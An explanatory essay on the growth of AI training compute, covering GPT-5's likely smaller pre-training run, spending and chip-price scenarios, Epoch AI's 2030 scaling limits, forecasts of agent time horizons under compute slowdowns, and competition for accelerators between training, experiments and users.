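Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier. This is an outside estimate, and the exact amounts are uncertain.

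Epoch AI's explanation starts with post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In late 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what previously took $200 million and $2 million, which cuts the total cost to about a ninth.

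Epoch AI argues that OpenAI also lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Each post-training experiment takes more compute on a larger model, and suitable problems and data take months to prepare. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

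GPT-4.5 was also difficult to train and expensive to run. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters because no single one had enough compute. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's and 10 times as much for its output tokens. Lockwood attributes the higher prices to the model's size. OpenAI may also have chosen a smaller GPT-5 to reduce running costs. Epoch AI gives this reason less weight, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller one.

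Training compute is harder to define when a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, because the smaller model's final run excludes much of the compute that made it good. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider slowdown in compute growth among leading models. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At five times a year, compute would have grown 56-fold over that period. The fivefold trend describes the runs with the most compute, which did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly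 outperforming its rivals.

The saving from post-training could not continue for long at the same pace. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI considers possible, it matches pre-training after eight months. Another tenfold increase would then make the whole run more than five times as expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI has not published a figure to confirm this.

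## What do prices and supply imply for the pace of frontier models?

Leading developers can probably keep increasing their compute three- to fourfold a year until about 2028, because OpenAI and Anthropic together use no more than about a fifth of the world's AI compute. After that, their growth would have to slow towards that of the whole industry, which is now closer to 2.5 times a year, unless capital spending more than doubled every year. Slower growth in compute would probably delay more capable models. Researchers disagree about how long the delay would be, since better algorithms and automated research could make up for some of the shortfall in compute.

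### How long until the next tenfold increase?

Training compute grows only if developers spend more or if each dollar buys more operations:

**Growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar**

The time to reach ten times as much compute is then ln 10 ÷ ln(yearly growth). Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. It cost about $500 million and xAI released it in July 2025, so it makes a convenient starting point:

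| Scenario | Spending per year | Operations per dollar per year | Compute per year | Time to ten times | Ten times Grok 4 | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | ×2.7 | ×1.85 | ×5 | 1.4 years | December 2026 | $2.1 billion |
| Spending doubles, price-performance grows 49% | ×2 | ×1.49 | ×2.98 | 2.1 years | August 2027 | $2.2 billion |
| Spending doubles, prices stall | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 | 3.3 years | November 2028 | $5 billion |
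| Spending is flat, price-performance grows 49% | ×1 | ×1.49 | ×1.49 | 5.8 years | April 2031 | $0.5 billion |

The 1.85 in the first row reflects shorter number formats and higher utilisation as well as cheaper chips. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the recent trend is growth of four to six times a year, so a tenfold increase takes 1.3 to 1.7 years. Developers publish too little about their 2026 models to show whether any of them is on that schedule.

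Spending matters more than price in these scenarios. Compared with doubling spending every year while prices fall, a tenfold increase in compute takes 1.2 years longer if prices stay flat and 3.7 years longer if spending does. If prices fall only about 21% a year, as 16-bit prices do, doubling spending every year gives a tenfold increase in 2.5 years.

Renters can do much worse for a time. A developer that doubled its budget while one-year H100 rents rose 40% could buy only 43% more operations.

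### What the largest companies plan to spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined spending plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase.

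Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion in 2027 is likely, which would be 37% above the midpoint of the 2026 plans. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion, which would be 59% above that midpoint but may cover more companies. With a 49% gain in price-performance, the computing power these companies buy would grow by a factor of 2.0 to 2.4 in a year. At those rates, a tenfold increase would take 2.7 to 3.2 years.

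Even that may be too optimistic, because the money must also pay for things other than accelerators, and the price of memory has risen steeply. About 35% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to data centres rather than servers and network equipment. A company that has the money may also have to wait for a data centre to be built. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Microsoft kept its guidance, but the difference is small.

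The four companies can no longer pay for this growth from their own income. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. The four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

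In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Stock market investors have become less patient since then. In late October, the four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in one day after publishing their results. They have signed too many contracts to stop quickly, and Google alone has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. But a further doubling every year would depend on lenders and shareholders, who now want to see what the investment earns.

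### How AI developers can grow faster than the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the cloud companies have increased their investment. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

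OpenAI's disclosures of its data centres' power capacity allow a check in physical units. Capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, which is growth of about fourfold a year. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and computing power somewhat faster because newer chips use less energy per operation.

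Both companies could expand this quickly because they began with a small share of the world's compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used an estimated 10–15% of it, and the two together used an estimated 15–20%. Even including xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably less than half. Recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and other cloud customers used most of the rest.

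That room will run out. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total only triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI now estimates that newly added capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total also grew only 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would reach 40% in a year and a half and would need every accelerator in the world by the middle of 2029, so their growth would have to slow before then.

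To keep growing fourfold a year from then on, they would need the whole industry to grow fourfold a year. With price-performance rising 49% a year, capital spending would have to rise 2.7-fold every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, roughly 7% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. It adds that growth would otherwise continue at a slower pace, because even flat spending adds new and better chips to the existing stock for years.

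Existing hardware is enough for the next tenfold increase in training compute. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it could complete a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about seven months. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A run of that size therefore depends mainly on whether a developer wants to commit so much hardware for so long.

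### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* asked whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. That growth would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which exceeds GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The study estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
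|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100s or equivalent | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in computing each step | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because training steps have to run one after another, and each step takes a minimum time for signals to pass through the layers and between chips. A developer can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model less.

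Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips. It based its estimate of the power needed on Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 training run would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of two, and training for three times as long by a factor of three. Together these reduce it by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

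Supply has mostly grown faster than the study assumed. It cited TSMC's plan to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year, which would have given about 87,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Several recent estimates for that date are around 130,000. The study also estimated that the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 for one developer to get a fifth of them. Buyers had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027.

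Power has also become available faster than the study estimated. Its central estimate was that US data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030, of which the best-supplied company might use 8 for one training run. OpenAI alone is planning for more than that in 2027. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the worldwide power requirement for AI at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, and by July it was in the tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

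Memory is so scarce that chip supply seems for now to be a tighter limit than power, the reverse of what Epoch AI expected. Its study assumed that AI chips would use about 20% of leading-edge wafers and mentioned only as a possibility that they would take over those production lines. Analysts now estimate that AI uses almost 60% of TSMC's 3nm output. Power could still become the main limit at a larger scale because it takes years to add. A new transmission line takes about ten years in the United States, a new power plant has waited five years on average for a grid connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive.

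Starting from Grok 4, compute has to grow only about threefold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, as in the second scenario above. That run would cost about $22 billion. If spending doubles every year but prices stop falling, the largest run in 2030 will be about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth as large. Fivefold annual growth would reach 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than even the study's highest estimate for power would allow.

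Epoch AI's weakest assumption is probably that a company would give up to 80% of its compute to a large training run when the run starts. OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, and research was only part of its total. A run lasts a few months, so its peak share of compute is higher than its share over a year, but 80% would leave little for users or experiments. The forecast of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is therefore still a good estimate of what developers could build, but a less reliable prediction of what they will build. Epoch AI's follow-up, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, also argues that scaling is likely to continue through 2030. Google DeepMind commissioned that report and has an interest in its conclusion.

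### What would a compute slowdown do to capabilities?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate how many years slower compute growth would delay advances in AI capability. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

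Their model has two parts. The time horizon, Y, depends on "effective compute", which is training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. The algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute, E, of their own:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**Yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes with more experiments, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows steadily, A settles into steady growth at λ/β times the rate of E. If developers also keep a constant split between training and experiments, this gives:

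**Growth in Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute**

All growth rates here are logarithmic, and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. The formula makes the time horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute. If a developer halves the growth rate of its compute, its time horizon grows more slowly because both its models and its stock of algorithmic ideas grow more slowly.

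Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for models with an unbalanced mix of size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. The points level off slightly at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive evidence.

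They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than if the past trend had continued.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for four doublings and every fourteen months after that. A milestone four doublings away arrives on time, and one eight doublings away arrives 28 months late. Agents have shorter horizons at 80% reliability than at 50%, so at 80% they have more doublings left to reach a given milestone when the slowdown begins.

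The seven-year estimate depends heavily on what happens after 2030. Whitfill and colleagues assume that OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its projected 2029–2030 rate for as long as necessary, although no company can forecast its budget that far ahead. They also use only OpenAI's plans, but another company might reach the milestone first. Allowing for the levelling-off at the top would lengthen the delays. For example, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would rise from two years to seven.

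Measurements up to 2026 cannot test the forecast slowdown, because compute growth has not slowed that much, but they can show whether time horizons are still growing at the old pace. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A threefold increase in a year means a doubling time of seven and a half months or less, so progress at least matched the trend.

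The model makes the growth rates of horizons and compute proportional, so a much shorter doubling time without faster growth in compute would count against it. If horizons doubled every four months while training compute still grew about fourfold a year, a γ of 0.45 would imply that algorithms were improving about 25-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold from past data, but their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37, so a 25-fold rate would not show that the model is wrong.

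### Can better algorithms make up for missing compute?

Algorithmic progress of 3.5 times a year means that a developer needs only 1/3.5 of the operations to get the same result a year later. If that continued at flat spending, effective compute would still grow 5.2-fold a year, since 1.49 × 3.5 is 5.2. The crux is whether algorithms would keep improving at that rate once compute slowed. Applying both assumptions to the four scenarios gives these doubling times for the time horizon, with λ/β at 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite:

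| Growth in compute per year | Algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year | Algorithms slow down with compute |
|---|---|---|
| ×5 | 6 months | 6 months |
| ×2.98 | 8 months | 9 months |
| ×2 | 9 months | 14 months |
| ×1.49 | 11 months | 24 months |

The disagreement hardly matters if growth is threefold a year, which current plans could support. It matters only if spending stops growing or prices stop falling.

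There is evidence that better algorithms can replace a good deal of compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because new reinforcement-learning methods got more out of each operation. Epoch AI also estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These declines overstate algorithmic progress because they also reflect cheaper chips, lower profit margins and small models trained on the answers of large ones.

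But developers found those methods by running experiments, using compute that grew several-fold a year. It is therefore hard to tell from past data which progress needed more compute and which would have happened anyway. How much developers spend on experiments suggests that they believe the extra compute helps.

Whitfill and colleagues also checked what happens if algorithmic progress depends on staff as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly.

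AI systems that do research could greatly speed up algorithmic progress. In the same formula, labour has a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33. If compute only doubled each year while effective research labour grew tenfold, algorithms would improve 5.4-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold in the past. In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

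OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026). This growth in use is weak evidence of how much faster the researchers make discoveries. Running the agents takes compute, and so does testing their ideas. With a fixed number of accelerators, a hundred times as many proposals would leave each proposal with a hundredth of the hardware. Automation would therefore raise the value of an accelerator-hour as well as a researcher's output, and it could make compute scarcer.

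### Training, experiments and users compete for the same chips

Cheaper computing has not reduced demand for accelerators. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a Jevons paradox, in which total spending on something rises as its price falls because people use so much more of it.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared the supply of tokens with demand. It estimated how fast the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and adjusted the result to fit 111 real tests. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts and 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with the 128,000-token prompts that long agentic tasks can involve.

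Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use as much as staff at Meta or Apple, which is probably too high for most of them. More worrying, capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process grows about tenfold. At these rates, demand would overtake supply between the spring of 2026 and early 2029 for prompts of 25,000 tokens, and may already have done so for the longest prompts.

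AI companies have begun to ration their compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their session limits faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million developers a week.

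Rationing can also slow training, though nobody outside the companies can measure by how much. Suppose a developer triples its compute in a year, but the share that serves users rises from half to two-thirds. The compute left for research then only doubles. The developer could protect its next large model by moving compute from experiments to the final training run. Raising that run's share of research compute from a tenth to a fifth would double its size without any new chips. But the developer could do this only a few times, and by Whitfill and colleagues' reasoning, it would later slow algorithmic progress.

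Serving users also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, so the choice is less stark over several years. Meta says its Muse agent is very compute-intensive and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If Meta succeeds, much of the compute Muse uses today could go to other work, unless cheaper service attracts ten times as much use.

### Leaders and followers

Lower prices help both the richest developers and those behind them. Suppose operations per dollar grow by 49% a year for three years. The developer that spent $500 million on the largest run can then buy 3.3 times as many operations with the same budget, and a competitor can match the original run for about $150 million. If algorithms also improve 3.5-fold a year and everyone learns the new methods, matching it would cost about $3.5 million. Cheaper compute therefore helps competitors reach any given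 capability quickly, but the leader keeps its advantage because it buys at the lower price too.

A follower's delay depends on the ratio of the two budgets:

**Delay = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)**

A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget trails the leader by the time effective compute takes to grow tenfold. That is about ten months if compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold. With flat spending and the same algorithmic progress, it is 17 months. A slowdown at the frontier would therefore lengthen the delay without putting the follower's models further behind in quality.

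This roughly matches what has happened, although the comparison covers only cybersecurity. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. One of the six, Z.ai, makes the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which performs on cybersecurity tests about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Followers may do better than the formula suggests because they can train on the leaders' outputs.

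A shortage affects followers more than a high price does, because chips go to the companies with contracts and early orders. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even a company with its own data centres can end up supplying a competitor. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.
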